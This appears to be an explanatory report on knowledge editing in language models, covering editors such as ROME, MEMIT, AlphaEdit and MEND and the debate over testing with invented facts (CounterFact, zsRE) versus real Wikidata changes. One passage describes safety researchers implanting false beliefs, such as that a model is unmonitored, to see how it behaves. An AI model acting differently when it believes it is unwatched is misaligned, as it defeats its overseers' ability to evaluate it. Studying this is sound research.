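# Invented facts or real changes: how to test knowledge editing in language models

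## How a fact is edited in a language model and how the edit is scored

Knowledge editing means changing individual facts in a trained language model's output without retraining the model. A language model learns facts from a very large body of text that ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, so it has no information about later events. A model whose text ends in the spring of 2022 will keep naming Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and retraining it fully to correct one name is very expensive. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that change the name and leave everything else as it was.

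Two edits will serve as examples. One moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give it as an illustration of what CounterFact contains, a widely used test set of deliberately false facts. The other replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the United Kingdom's head of government. It comes from Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, who compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from April 2021 and April 2023. (Liz Truss, who held the office for seven weeks in between, falls through the gap between the two copies.)

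Researchers use the same methods to make invented edits, such as moving the Louvre to Rome, and real updates, such as changing the British prime minister from Johnson to Sunak. People want these methods for changes like the Sunak edit. The Louvre edit is useful as a test because hardly any text puts the museum in Rome, so if a model answers "Rome" afterwards, the edit is almost certainly the reason. Researchers disagree about how well success with the Louvre edit predicts success with the Sunak edit.

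### Triples, edits and ripple effects

Most of this work represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, written (s, r, o → o*). The two examples become (The Louvre, city, Paris → Rome) and (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

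In this field, an editor is any procedure that takes a model and a set of edits and returns a model that should answer in line with those edits. The procedure does not have to change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a method that only puts the new fact in front of each question also counts.

Changing one fact usually changes others. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other triples that the model must add, change or drop to match the world after the edit. They call the size of that set the edit's severity, and it varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city, whereas giving the musician Prince one more sibling changes very little else.

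### How the main families of editor work

Locate-and-edit methods start by looking for where a model stores a fact. Today's language models are transformers, in which each token (a word or part of one) becomes a vector and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal values. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which made "Seattle" less likely, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal value at a time. The values that made "Seattle" likely again were concentrated at the last token of the subject's name, and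 most of the effect there came from MLPs in the middle layers.

Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix W in such an MLP as a lookup table. A key vector k stands for the subject, and the product Wk carries what the model has stored about it. For the Louvre, ROME computes a key k\* by averaging over short texts that end in the museum's name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes "Rome" the likely answer, and writes the pair into the matrix:

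Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so Ŵ now stores the new fact. The matrix C, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys of other subjects and is used to limit how much the edit disturbs those subjects.

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built on it, handles thousands. It stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁, measures the gap R between what W returns for them now and what it should return, and solves a single least-squares problem:

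Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ represents the old keys, with a weight that sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. This open model from 2021 has six billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but many editing experiments still use it.

MEMIT has to balance preserving old facts against storing new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this trade-off. It uses a projection P to restrict the weight change Δ to directions that the old keys K₀ do not use (their null space). Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, where W is the original weight matrix, and the output for those keys stays the same. The proof is sound, but it covers only the keys in K₀, which come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and in practice the method treats nearly unused directions as unused.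 *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main editing scores on the original models and found that the protection wears off after about 5,000 successive edits.

MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), instead learns how to edit. Ordinary training uses a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight so that the desired answer becomes more likely. MEND trains small auxiliary networks to turn the gradient for a single correction into a better-targeted weight change. The gradient's size makes this difficult, since a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries. But the gradient from one token is the product of two vectors, so the auxiliary networks can work on those vectors, which together contain about 20,000 numbers. The networks are trained with a loss that falls when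 the edited model correctly answers a reworded version of the question and rises when its output on an unrelated question changes.

Plain fine-tuning continues training the model on the sentence that states the new fact, and it overfits badly. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on single false facts, the model always gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one, but it also got nearly 90 percent of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. Limiting how far the weights could move protected most of the neighbouring subjects, but the new fact was then more probable than the old one on fewer than half of the reworded prompts.

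One way to avoid overfitting to a single sentence is to train on many documents about the new fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Believe It or Not*, using synthetic document fine-tuning. They first write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the new fact holds. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and ideas for each type, and writes, criticises and revises the full texts. The researchers train on a mix of 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using LoRA, which adds small matrices to the weights and needs less compute than full fine-tuning. Without the web pages, and without a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model brings up the new fact in answers on unrelated subjects.

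In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, such as "The president of USA is Joe Biden", before the question and does not change the model's weights. This takes very little computation for one fact, but a prompt has limited space, so many edits have to be stored in a searchable memory. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, use a retriever that fetches the four stored edits closest to each question. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, splits a complicated question into sub-questions, drafts an answer to each and checks the draft against the stored edits before continuing. Some memory-based editors also involve training, such as SERAC, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes as training a separate model for questions that touch the edited facts and leaving the original model unchanged.

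### Efficacy, generalization, specificity and multi-hop accuracy

Suppose a model is edited to say that the Louvre is in Rome. Efficacy measures whether the model answers "Rome" when given the wording used in the edit. Generalization measures whether it still does so when the question is reworded, for example as "Where would a visitor to Paris or Rome find the Louvre?" Specificity measures whether facts that the edit should not affect stay the same, such as the Musée d'Orsay being in Paris. Many papers call these three measures reliability, generality and locality. Some also measure fluency, because a badly edited model can start repeating the new word over and over.

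*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends generality to any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, which includes much of the ripple effect. Most earlier work applies the term only to rewordings, and this report uses that narrower sense.

The specificity score depends heavily on which other facts the tester picks. In zsRE, an older question-answering set that many editing papers use, the control question is about a random unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues found that this barely detects damage. On GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every editor they tried scored between 23 and 25 percent, as did the unedited model. They instead tested near neighbours, which are subjects that share the old object, such as other sights in Paris. This works for cities and professions but not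 for population figures, since no other town is likely to have exactly as many inhabitants. *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) therefore picks similar subjects and measures how much the edit lowers the probability the model gives to their correct answers.

Multi-hop accuracy tests whether the model can use the new fact. A multi-hop question needs a chain of triples in which the object of one is the subject of the next. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" depends on (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). After the Sunak edit, the right answer is Akshata Murty, although she does not appear in the edit. Zhong and colleagues write three versions of each question and leniently count a success if the model answers any of them correctly. Even so, on their counterfactual set, GPT-J recalled 96 percent of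 the new facts after MEMIT's edits but answered only 7 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it answered 40.5 percent of the original versions correctly.

### Comparing probabilities and reading the answer

One way to decide whether a model "gives" an answer is to compare two probabilities, as Meng and colleagues do for CounterFact. An edit has efficacy if the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one after the edit, or P(o\*) > P(o). Generalization uses the same test on reworded prompts. Specificity requires the old object to remain more probable than the new one for each neighbour.

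The comparison ignores every other answer. Suppose the prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of" and the probabilities, which are made up, come out like this:

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Rome | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Milan | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| All other words together | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The edit passes because Rome's probability, 0.08, is higher than Paris's, 0.03. But if no single word in the last row reaches Milan's 0.41, a model that writes its likeliest word would put the Louvre in Milan. The specificity test has the same flaw, because the Musée d'Orsay passes as long as Paris is more likely than Rome, even if the model has moved the museum to Lyon.

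Ammar Khodja and colleagues found something like this in real data when they applied the comparison to an unedited GPT-J, using changes in the world that postdate its training text. The new object was more probable than the old one in 44.6 percent of cases. On average the two probabilities differed by only 1.4 percentage points, so much of that figure probably reflects near-chance differences between two answers the model was unlikely to write. Many papers therefore report the size of the gap, P(o\*) − P(o), along with the pass rate. After MEMIT's edits, 94.4 percent of reworded prompts passed, and the average gap was 42 percentage points.

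The alternatives look at what the model would write. One checks whether each word of the expected answer is the model's top choice, usually while feeding it the correct preceding words (teacher forcing). Another lets the model write freely and searches the text for the expected answer. Pohl and colleagues scored the same four editors by all three methods on CounterFact, with GPT-J and 16 edits at a time. MEMIT scored best on the comparison of probabilities, with 0.866. It scored 0.462 on the search of generated text, behind simple in-context editing at 0.511, and came last on the word-by-word check, with 0.312.

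Searching free text for the expected answer also produces errors, mostly false positives, and these become more common as the text gets longer. In one example, the prompt is "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer is Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and, several sentences later, mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The search counted this mention of Rome as a correct answer.

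All of these scores can be computed on any of three kinds of test material. Counterfactual edits, like the one about the Louvre, supply a false fact invented for the test. Real updates, like the one about Sunak, supply a fact that became true after a given date. Simulated events are invented events set in the future that contradict nothing the model has learned. The benchmark in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses invented typhoons and football tournaments set in the early 2030s.

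## The case for testing on invented facts

The researchers who first tested editors on invented answers wanted to keep models up to date. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) mention heads of state and country populations as facts that become obsolete. Their example edit is a true correction, which changes the model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". But they define an edit more loosely, as a question, the model's current answer and an alternative answer that does not have to be true.

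### How zsRE came to contain false answers

De Cao and colleagues took test questions from zsRE, a dataset of about 150,000 questions on facts from Wikipedia, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" (Sporting Al Riyadi Beirut). Omer Levy and colleagues built it in 2017 for zero-shot relation extraction, which means finding kinds of facts that a system was not trained on.

De Cao and colleagues generated the alternative answers with beam search, which keeps several of a model's highest-ranked answers instead of only the top one. If a model's first guess for Kanaan's team were one Lebanese club and its second guess another, the edit might make the second guess the model's top answer. Mitchell and colleagues did much the same with the top-ranked answers of BART, a small question-answering model. They wanted the new answers to resemble those that people would ask for in practice.

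Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, give a different reason for the false answers in zsRE, which is that the model should not have seen the target facts before. This aim conflicts somewhat with making the answers plausible, because an answer that the model already ranks second is plausible but leaves the editor very little to do.

Meng and colleagues use a version of zsRE that keeps the true answers, so zsRE scores in different papers may not measure the same thing. With true answers, the score also includes answers the model could already give before the edit. GPT-2 XL scored 22 percent without any editing.

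### Easy edits and the making of CounterFact

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) measured how much easier it is to make a model give one of its own candidate answers than to correct its mistakes. They trained an editor that, like MEND, learns how to change the weights, and applied it to a small model that answers zsRE questions. Edits succeeded 97.4 percent of the time when the new answer was one of the model's candidates, and 94.5 percent of the time when it was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The failure rate roughly doubled, from 2.6 to 5.5 percent, and Hase and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well editors fix models.

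Hase and colleagues recommended testing editors only on corrections, where a wrong answer becomes a right one. Meng and colleagues cite the same problem but solve it differently, by collecting false facts that start with low probabilities. It is therefore slightly awkward to cite Hase and colleagues in support of CounterFact, since they argue against changing a model's answers arbitrarily. Still, invented facts have the practical advantage that a tester can use the same ones, such as the Louvre being in Rome, for different models. Corrections would require a new set for each model, because different models get different questions wrong.

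Each CounterFact record starts from a true triple in ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings for each relation. Meng and colleagues replace the object with a false one drawn at random from ParaRel facts with the same relation, so a city replaces a city and a sport replaces a sport. They use one phrasing for the edit and two for the rewordings. For specificity, they search Wikidata for neighbours and choose ten prompts about them. CounterFact has 21,919 records, with 20,391 subjects and 749 objects.

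Pohl and colleagues print a table showing a record that changes the composer Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris. The table has one prompt of each kind.

| Part of the record | Prompt | Expected answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Leonardo Balada found employment in | Paris |
| Rewording | (A sentence about an army camp) Leonardo Balada worked in | Paris |
| Neighbour with the old object | Carlo Rovelli was employed in | Pittsburgh |
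| Subject that already has the new object | Salvador Dalí used to work in | Paris |

A record also contains openings for longer texts. Meng and colleagues have the edited model continue these, then compare its vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles on subjects that really have the new object, here people who worked in Paris. This helps catch a model that has only learned to repeat "Paris" after one phrase.

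CounterFact's rewordings put irrelevant text before the prompt, and Yang and colleagues found that this makes a large difference to the results. After editing with their own method, a form of fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 33 percent of the rewordings and Qwen2.5 7B to 12 percent. When they added five random openings to the training text for each edit, the figures rose to 51 and 45 percent. A low generalization score on CounterFact may therefore mean that irrelevant text disrupts the model's answers, rather than that the model has learned only one wording of the fact.

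Meng and colleagues summarise the results for the edit prompts in two numbers. For N records with old objects oᵢ and new objects oᵢ\*, they are:

Efficacy Score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[P(oᵢ\*) > P(oᵢ)]

Efficacy Magnitude = (1/N) Σᵢ (P(oᵢ\*) − P(oᵢ))

The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the percentage of records in which the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one, and the magnitude is the average gap between the two probabilities. On unedited GPT-J, the score was 16.3 percent and the magnitude was −7.2 percentage points. So most of the false facts start out less probable than the true ones, though in about one record in six the false object is already more probable. After ROME's edits, the score was 99.9 percent and the magnitude was 99.4 points.

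### What testers gain from a false target

A model is unlikely to have seen an invented fact in training. Ensuring this with real facts takes extra work. Yang and colleagues also tested on WikiBigEdit, a large set of real facts from Wikipedia, and had to remove every question that any of their three models could already answer. Invented facts mostly avoid this problem, but a composer, for example, can work in more than one city, so an invented workplace could turn out to be true. CounterFact has also been public since 2022, so newer models may have trained on copies of it.

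The tester knows roughly what the model would have answered before the edit. Pohl and colleagues ran an unedited GPT-J on both sets with the same word-by-word check, and it scored 27.8 percent on zsRE and 9.5 percent on CounterFact, so an editor that did nothing would get more than a quarter of the marks on zsRE. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a much newer kind of model scored 36.9 percent on zsRE and 9.5 percent on CounterFact before editing. Because each CounterFact record includes the old object, the tester can also tell an edit that failed to remove the old answer from one that produced some third answer.

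Invented facts are also practically unlimited. CounterFact has about 60 objects per relation, so pairing each record with every other object for its relation would yield roughly 1.3 million edits, with no need to wait for real facts to change. Yang and colleagues applied 100,000 zsRE edits to a model with 72 billion parameters, and it gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. This advantage in quantity has shrunk, since WikiBigEdit has more than 500,000 questions about real facts, but someone who needs, say, 5,000 changes to a single relation can still make them up.

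Finally, the same invented edits work for models with different knowledge cutoffs. The Sunak edit was new information for a model whose training text ended in the spring of 2022. For a model trained a year later, it would have changed nothing, and it is now out of date because Keir Starmer replaced Sunak in 2024. The Louvre edit is equally false for all of these models. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026), for example, compares editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, which came out in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The edits are still harder on some models than on others. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2 percent of CounterFact records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3 percent.

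### The stress-test argument

A more ambitious argument for invented facts is that they are a stress test. A model has been trained on a huge number of texts that place the Louvre in Paris, and an edit that moves the museum elsewhere has to override all of them. A change of prime minister is a small edit by comparison. If an editor can override an answer that the model strongly favours, it can surely record the result of an election.

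There is some evidence for the first half of this claim, that invented facts start further behind. On an unedited GPT-J, the new object starts ahead of the old one in only 16.3 percent of CounterFact records, compared with the 44.6 percent that Ammar Khodja and colleagues found for real changes.

It is less clear that the beliefs are firm. Before editing, GPT-J gave the true object a probability only 7.2 percentage points higher than the false one on average. The gap could be small even if the beliefs are firm, because a prompt like "Leonardo Balada found employment in" has many reasonable continuations, which share the probability. But few of CounterFact's 20,391 subjects can be as famous as the Louvre, and a six-billion-parameter model may have only weakly learned where Balada worked.

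How hard an edit is seems to depend on how unlikely the new answer was before the edit, not on whether it is false. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, the true answers were harder to install than the alternatives, because the alternatives came from the model's own guesses. A tester can also find true facts that are unlikely.

The bigger problem is that the argument also assumes that real updates are never harder in other ways, and they might be in several. CounterFact takes its new objects from other facts in the same collection, so they are mostly things like Paris, which the model has plenty of information about. The model may have hardly any information about a newly elected leader. An election also changes other facts, and the edited model should still be able to say that Boris Johnson used to be prime minister. An editor could be very good at overriding old answers and bad at these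 other tasks.

An editor that succeeded on invented edits but failed on real ones, with the same model, number of edits, form of question and scoring, would refute the argument. Yang and colleagues' results come close, because scores on invented edits greatly overestimated performance on real facts. They applied 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and scored the answers it wrote freely. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer for 94 percent of the invented edits in CounterFact but only 65 percent of the real facts in WikiBigEdit. With MEMIT, the figures were 72 and 11 percent.

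However, this doesn't show that being real makes facts harder to edit. The same experiment included zsRE, which has invented answers, and AlphaEdit scored 65 percent there too. MEMIT scored 26 percent on zsRE, so most of its drop also appears on invented facts. The two sets of questions may be more difficult than CounterFact's prompts, perhaps because their answers are longer or more varied. A cleaner experiment would use the same kind of question with both true and false answers, which is roughly what MQuAKE makes possible.

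Even if the stress test's premise were true, only a pass would be informative. An editor that failed on CounterFact might still work for real updates, since the failure could come from the conflict between the false fact and everything else the model has learned.

### Experiments that need a false fact

In some research the experimenter wants a false fact, and none of these objections apply. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study where models store facts, not as a practical way to update models. They reasoned that if they could insert a new association at a particular place, and the change carried over to new wordings without affecting other subjects, they had understood something about how storage works. They tried this at every layer of GPT-2 XL and at different words in the prompt. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and generalization peaked at the 18th of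 the model's 48 layers, which fits the results of their noise experiments.

A false fact makes the effects of such an edit easy to see. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. After the edit with ROME, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, a claim it is unlikely to have copied from anywhere. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, which is wrong but matches its output before the edit. After the edit with MEND, it described Millikan as a medical researcher too.

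Researchers dispute whether this kind of experiment locates facts. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning almost any part of almost any layer produced near-perfect success on the edited questions, though generalization varied much more between layers. Successful editing at one place is therefore weak evidence that the model kept the fact there. The dispute is about what the experiments prove, and using true facts instead of invented ones would not settle it.

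Safety researchers also have reasons to implant false beliefs. For instance, they might want a model to believe that nobody is monitoring it, so they can see how it behaves, or to hold false information about how to make a weapon. They therefore need to know whether an editing method can make a model accept something untrue, which Slocum and colleagues study using synthetic documents. Hase and colleagues warn that methods for correcting a model's beliefs could also plant harmful ones, and that it may not be possible to separate the two uses. Tests with false facts can help measure how easy it is to plant such beliefs.

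### Current use of CounterFact and zsRE

CounterFact and zsRE are still the usual main tests in 2026. *KLOD* (2026) evaluates new editing on both sets, as do Cai and colleagues, and Suresh and Hariharan used 2,000 edits from each to check AlphaEdit's results. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is mainly about related facts, but it also includes 2,000 edits from each set and calls both widely used. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) adds a Chinese and English version of zsRE.

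Some researchers combine CounterFact with newer sets. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses 975 CounterFact edits. It also uses RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues built to test ripple effects, and EVOKE, which tests whether an editor has overfitted to the wording of the edit. Cai and colleagues add MQuAKE for multi-hop questions. Researchers probably keep the old sets partly so that readers can compare a new editor's scores with those of earlier editors.

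But CounterFact is no longer difficult in the way that Meng and colleagues intended. In the *Joint Neighborhood Optimization* experiments on Qwen2.5 1.5B, seven editors scored between 97.6 and 98.5 percent on efficacy. Three of the editors that Cai and colleagues compared reached 99 percent or more, but scored 97, 67 and 59 percent on the reworded prompts. CounterFact can therefore still separate good editors from weaker ones, but mostly through questions related to the edit.

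## The case for testing on real changes

Supporters of real updates argue that if the purpose of editing is to keep models up to date, a test should contain things that have actually changed, such as heads of government, football transfers and population figures. Ammar Khodja and colleagues complain that the edits in zsRE and CounterFact look nothing like this. They give the example of changing Albert Einstein's field from physics to biology, and ask whether E = mc² would then be a result of biology too. Nobody knows, so there is no way to mark the edited model's answer right or wrong.

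Zeng, Shan and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint in *FAME*, using the American presidency as an example. A model with an outdated answer should be given the name of the current president, but the usual tests would replace one wrong name with another, such as Tom Cruise. Their standard, which they call "practicality", requires factual, diverse and high-quality data and an efficient editor that works on many kinds of task. They also want the edits themselves to be useful. Thousands of CounterFact edits leave a model worse informed, whereas true edits could go straight into use.

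A test can predict how well an editing method works without resembling its use, so supporters of real updates can't rely only on the purpose of editing. They also need to show that real updates require different things of an editor than invented facts do. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that CounterFact only replaces one entity with another. In their set of replacements, 6,913 of the 12,491 distinct objects are numbers, dates or other strings. Many real changes also add or end a fact without replacing anything. Still, editors' scores on the researchers' replacements were similar to those on CounterFact, so these differences may matter less than they seem to.

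### True facts that may never have changed

FAME uses real facts but largely doesn't test updates. Zeng and colleagues collected current triples from Wikidata and from DBpedia, a similar database that draws on Wikipedia, using 86 relations that exist in both. They dropped questions with more than one right answer, such as "Who is the director of Hope Springs?", because two films have that title. They then checked 100 random triples against other sources, such as government websites, and found 96 correct.

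FAME's 128,000 items cover far fewer facts. About 20,000 triples have six items each, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a multiple-choice question and a control question about another subject. The other 8,000 items are multi-hop questions and dialogues.

These triples record what is true now, but not the earlier answer. Some relations, such as head of government and head coach, change often, but place of birth, mother and film director hardly ever do. If a model names the wrong director for a film, the edit corrects a mistake or fills a gap. That is useful, but closer to the corrections that Hase and colleagues recommended than to an update. A test of updating needs evidence that a fact changed, and preferably the date.

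### Comparing two copies of Wikidata

The usual way to find changes is to compare two dated copies of a database and list what differs, which is called a snapshot difference. Wikidata is the obvious choice because it is public and enormous. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikidata has more than 120 million entries and that people and bots edit it 300 to 1,100 times a minute.

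But many of these edits have nothing to do with events. Cortés and colleagues mention corrections, vandalism and disagreements over how to represent a fact. Wikidata seldom records the reason for a change. Its editors can mark a statement as preferred or deprecated and give a reason, but only 4 percent of preferred statements and 35 percent of deprecated ones have one.

Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem when they built MQuAKE-T, the part of their benchmark that contains real updates. Most of the differences between their two copies of Wikidata were schema changes, meaning changes in how Wikidata classifies things. The *Encyclopédie*, for instance, had gone from being an "encyclopedia" to being a "written work", although the book itself hadn't changed. They therefore hand-picked six relations whose changes were likely to be real. All the resulting edits concern who holds a position.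 This makes MQuAKE-T fairly clean but very narrow, and an editor could do well on it just by being good at replacing officeholders. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this is why MEND did surprisingly well.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, also warn that an edit to Wikipedia or Wikidata need not reflect a change in the world. They compared the August and September 2021 versions of Wikidata and found 1,209,272 facts that were new or had a new object. They filtered these automatically, keeping a fact only if the Wikipedia article on its subject had also changed that month and contained the name of the object. This left 2,329 facts. Further rules, such as dropping objects longer than five words, reduced the number to 1,776, or about 0.15 percent of the original list.

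This filter suits Jang and colleagues' aim of training a model on each month's changed text and then testing what it had learned. But it doesn't exclude old facts. If someone adds a nineteenth-century painter's birthplace to both Wikidata and Wikipedia in the same month, it counts as a change. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that both sites have gaps, so a new entry may describe something that has long been true.

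### Following one fact through WikiFactDiff

Ammar Khodja and colleagues instead compare Wikidata as it stood on 4 January 2021 and on 27 February 2023. They chose the first date so that the new facts would come after the Pile, the text used to train GPT-J. Donald Trump was still president of the United States on the first date, and Joe Biden took office sixteen days later. This change passes through every stage of their method.

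They first clean both copies by removing deprecated statements, web links, identifiers from other databases and anything about an entity without a Wikipedia article. They also remove coordinates, because tiny rounding differences made identical locations look different, and statements that make little sense without further details. For example, the triple that gives the film *Se7en* a review score of 83 percent leaves out that the score comes from Rotten Tomatoes. If a relation allows only one value at a time, they keep the most recent dated value or the one that Wikidata marks as preferred. For the American head of government, this leaves Trump in the old copy and Biden in the new one.

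Next comes the subtraction. If W_old and W_new are the cleaned sets of triples, it produces three groups:

F⁻ = W_old \ W_new (only in the old copy)

F⁺ = W_new \ W_old (only in the new copy)

F⁰ = W_old ∩ W_new (in both)

Trump's triple falls into F⁻ and Biden's into F⁺.

They then look for new entities, which appear only in F⁺ and have a creation date (such as a birth, launch or publication date) after 4 January 2021. ChatGPT qualifies with a recorded date of 30 November 2022, so every triple about it counts as new. Biden doesn't qualify, so his triple doesn't count as new at this stage. The date requirement excludes older entities that editors have only recently added to Wikidata.

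The next stage labels each triple. A new fact became true between the two dates, an obsolete one stopped being true, and a static one was true at both. An ordered list of rules assigns the labels, and the first rule that fits a triple decides. Biden's term began between the two dates, so his triple is new. Trump's is then obsolete, because it is the only other value for a relation that allows one at a time. Ammar Khodja and colleagues show the following results, among others:

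| Subject | Relation | Object | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | head of government | Donald Trump | obsolete |
| USA | head of government | Joe Biden | new |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Portugal national team | static |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Juventus | obsolete |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Al-Nassr | new |
| ChatGPT | instance of | language model | new |

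Dates can also reveal changes that the subtraction misses. Wikidata lists Elizabeth II as Head of the Commonwealth from 6 February 1952 to 8 September 2022. After her death, editors could mark the fact as obsolete by adding the end date, which would leave the same triple in both copies.

Ronaldo also played for Manchester United between his time at Juventus and at Al-Nassr. The method leaves out that spell because it began and ended between the two copies, just as Liz Truss is missing from MQuAKE. The full edit history could fill such gaps. Cortés and colleagues extracted it up to June 2025, with the time of each change, but it takes up 4.43 terabytes.

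Finally, Ammar Khodja and colleagues discard any group of triples with the same subject and relation if they cannot label every triple in it. They also discard groups whose triples are all static. The American group contains one obsolete triple and one new one, so they keep it as a replacement. The finished dataset has 327,688 updates.

### Late entries and missing dates

A fact can enter Wikidata years after it became true. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited Wikidata-based questions about obscure subjects and found that about 75 percent of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019.

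If someone had corrected Roku's address in 2022, a simple comparison of the copies from 2021 and 2023 would appear to show a move from Los Gatos to San Jose in that period. A model trained on text from 2020 might already give San Jose as the answer, and the test would wrongly credit the knowledge editor. WikiFactDiff's rules would not label San Jose as new if the correction gave 2019 as its start date or gave no date, so this change would be left out.

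These cautious rules also exclude real changes that nobody dated. And they don't help when nobody has corrected Wikidata yet. Roku's old address would then look like an unchanged fact, and could even become a control fact.

Some late entries still get through. For example, the new copy may give a population figure for a little-known village where the old copy has none, even though the village already had a population. Ammar Khodja and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such cases among the relations added to existing subjects, which make up nearly half of the updates. Dates don't help catch plain errors either. The same audit found that Wikidata often names the foundry as the creator of a bronze sculpture, so it credits one of Giacometti's walking men to Susse Frères.

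### Adding neighbours and test sentences

A test of editing needs control facts and wording as well as a list of changes. To find control facts, Ammar Khodja and colleagues describe each entity by the things Wikidata links it to, giving rare links more weight, and compare these descriptions. From the 500 entities most similar to the edited subject, they take up to ten that have the same relation. For the United States, the controls would probably be other countries and their heads of government.

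The neighbours' answers come from the old copy, which makes sense for a single edit to an old model. But if someone applied all the updates together, some of those answers should change too. For example, Britain could be a control for the American edit, with Boris Johnson as the answer to preserve, even though the British answer should also be updated.

ChatGPT wrote ten sentences for each of about 26,000 sample triples. The researchers kept the sentences that contained the subject and ended with the object, replaced both with blanks, and chose the five most frequent patterns for each relation. Choosing by frequency removes patterns that fit only a few subjects, such as "Danish actress \_\_\_\_ was born in \_\_\_\_". The Biden edit could use a sentence like "The head of government of the USA is Joe Biden". Other patterns, cut off before the name, would test what the model had learned.

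Automatic wording also introduces errors. Zeng and colleagues checked the question templates that ChatGPT had written for FAME, found that 2.6 percent were wrong, and corrected them by hand. A common mistake was to swap the subject and object, so that a question about what someone owns became one about who owns them.

Automating all this lets testers repeat it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues released their code, so others can choose two later dates to suit a newer model, and *WikiBigEdit* (2025) describes a similar process that runs again with each new copy of Wikidata. Repeating the process matters because the Biden edit, like the Sunak edit, is now out of date.

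### Answers that already exist

The consequences of a real change have already happened, so testers can look up the right answers instead of deciding what they should be, as they must with an invented fact. After the Biden edit, for example, they can check who the head of government's spouse is, who was vice president at the time, or what Trump did next.

Invented edits can make the right answer unclear, as one example from MQuAKE shows. It makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The expected answer is Beijing, because Wikidata lists the university as Watt's employer. But this assumes that an eighteenth-century engineer could create a film from 2008 and still count as an employee of the university. A model might reasonably conclude that the creator of a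 Pixar film worked for Pixar and answer Emeryville, which the test would mark wrong.

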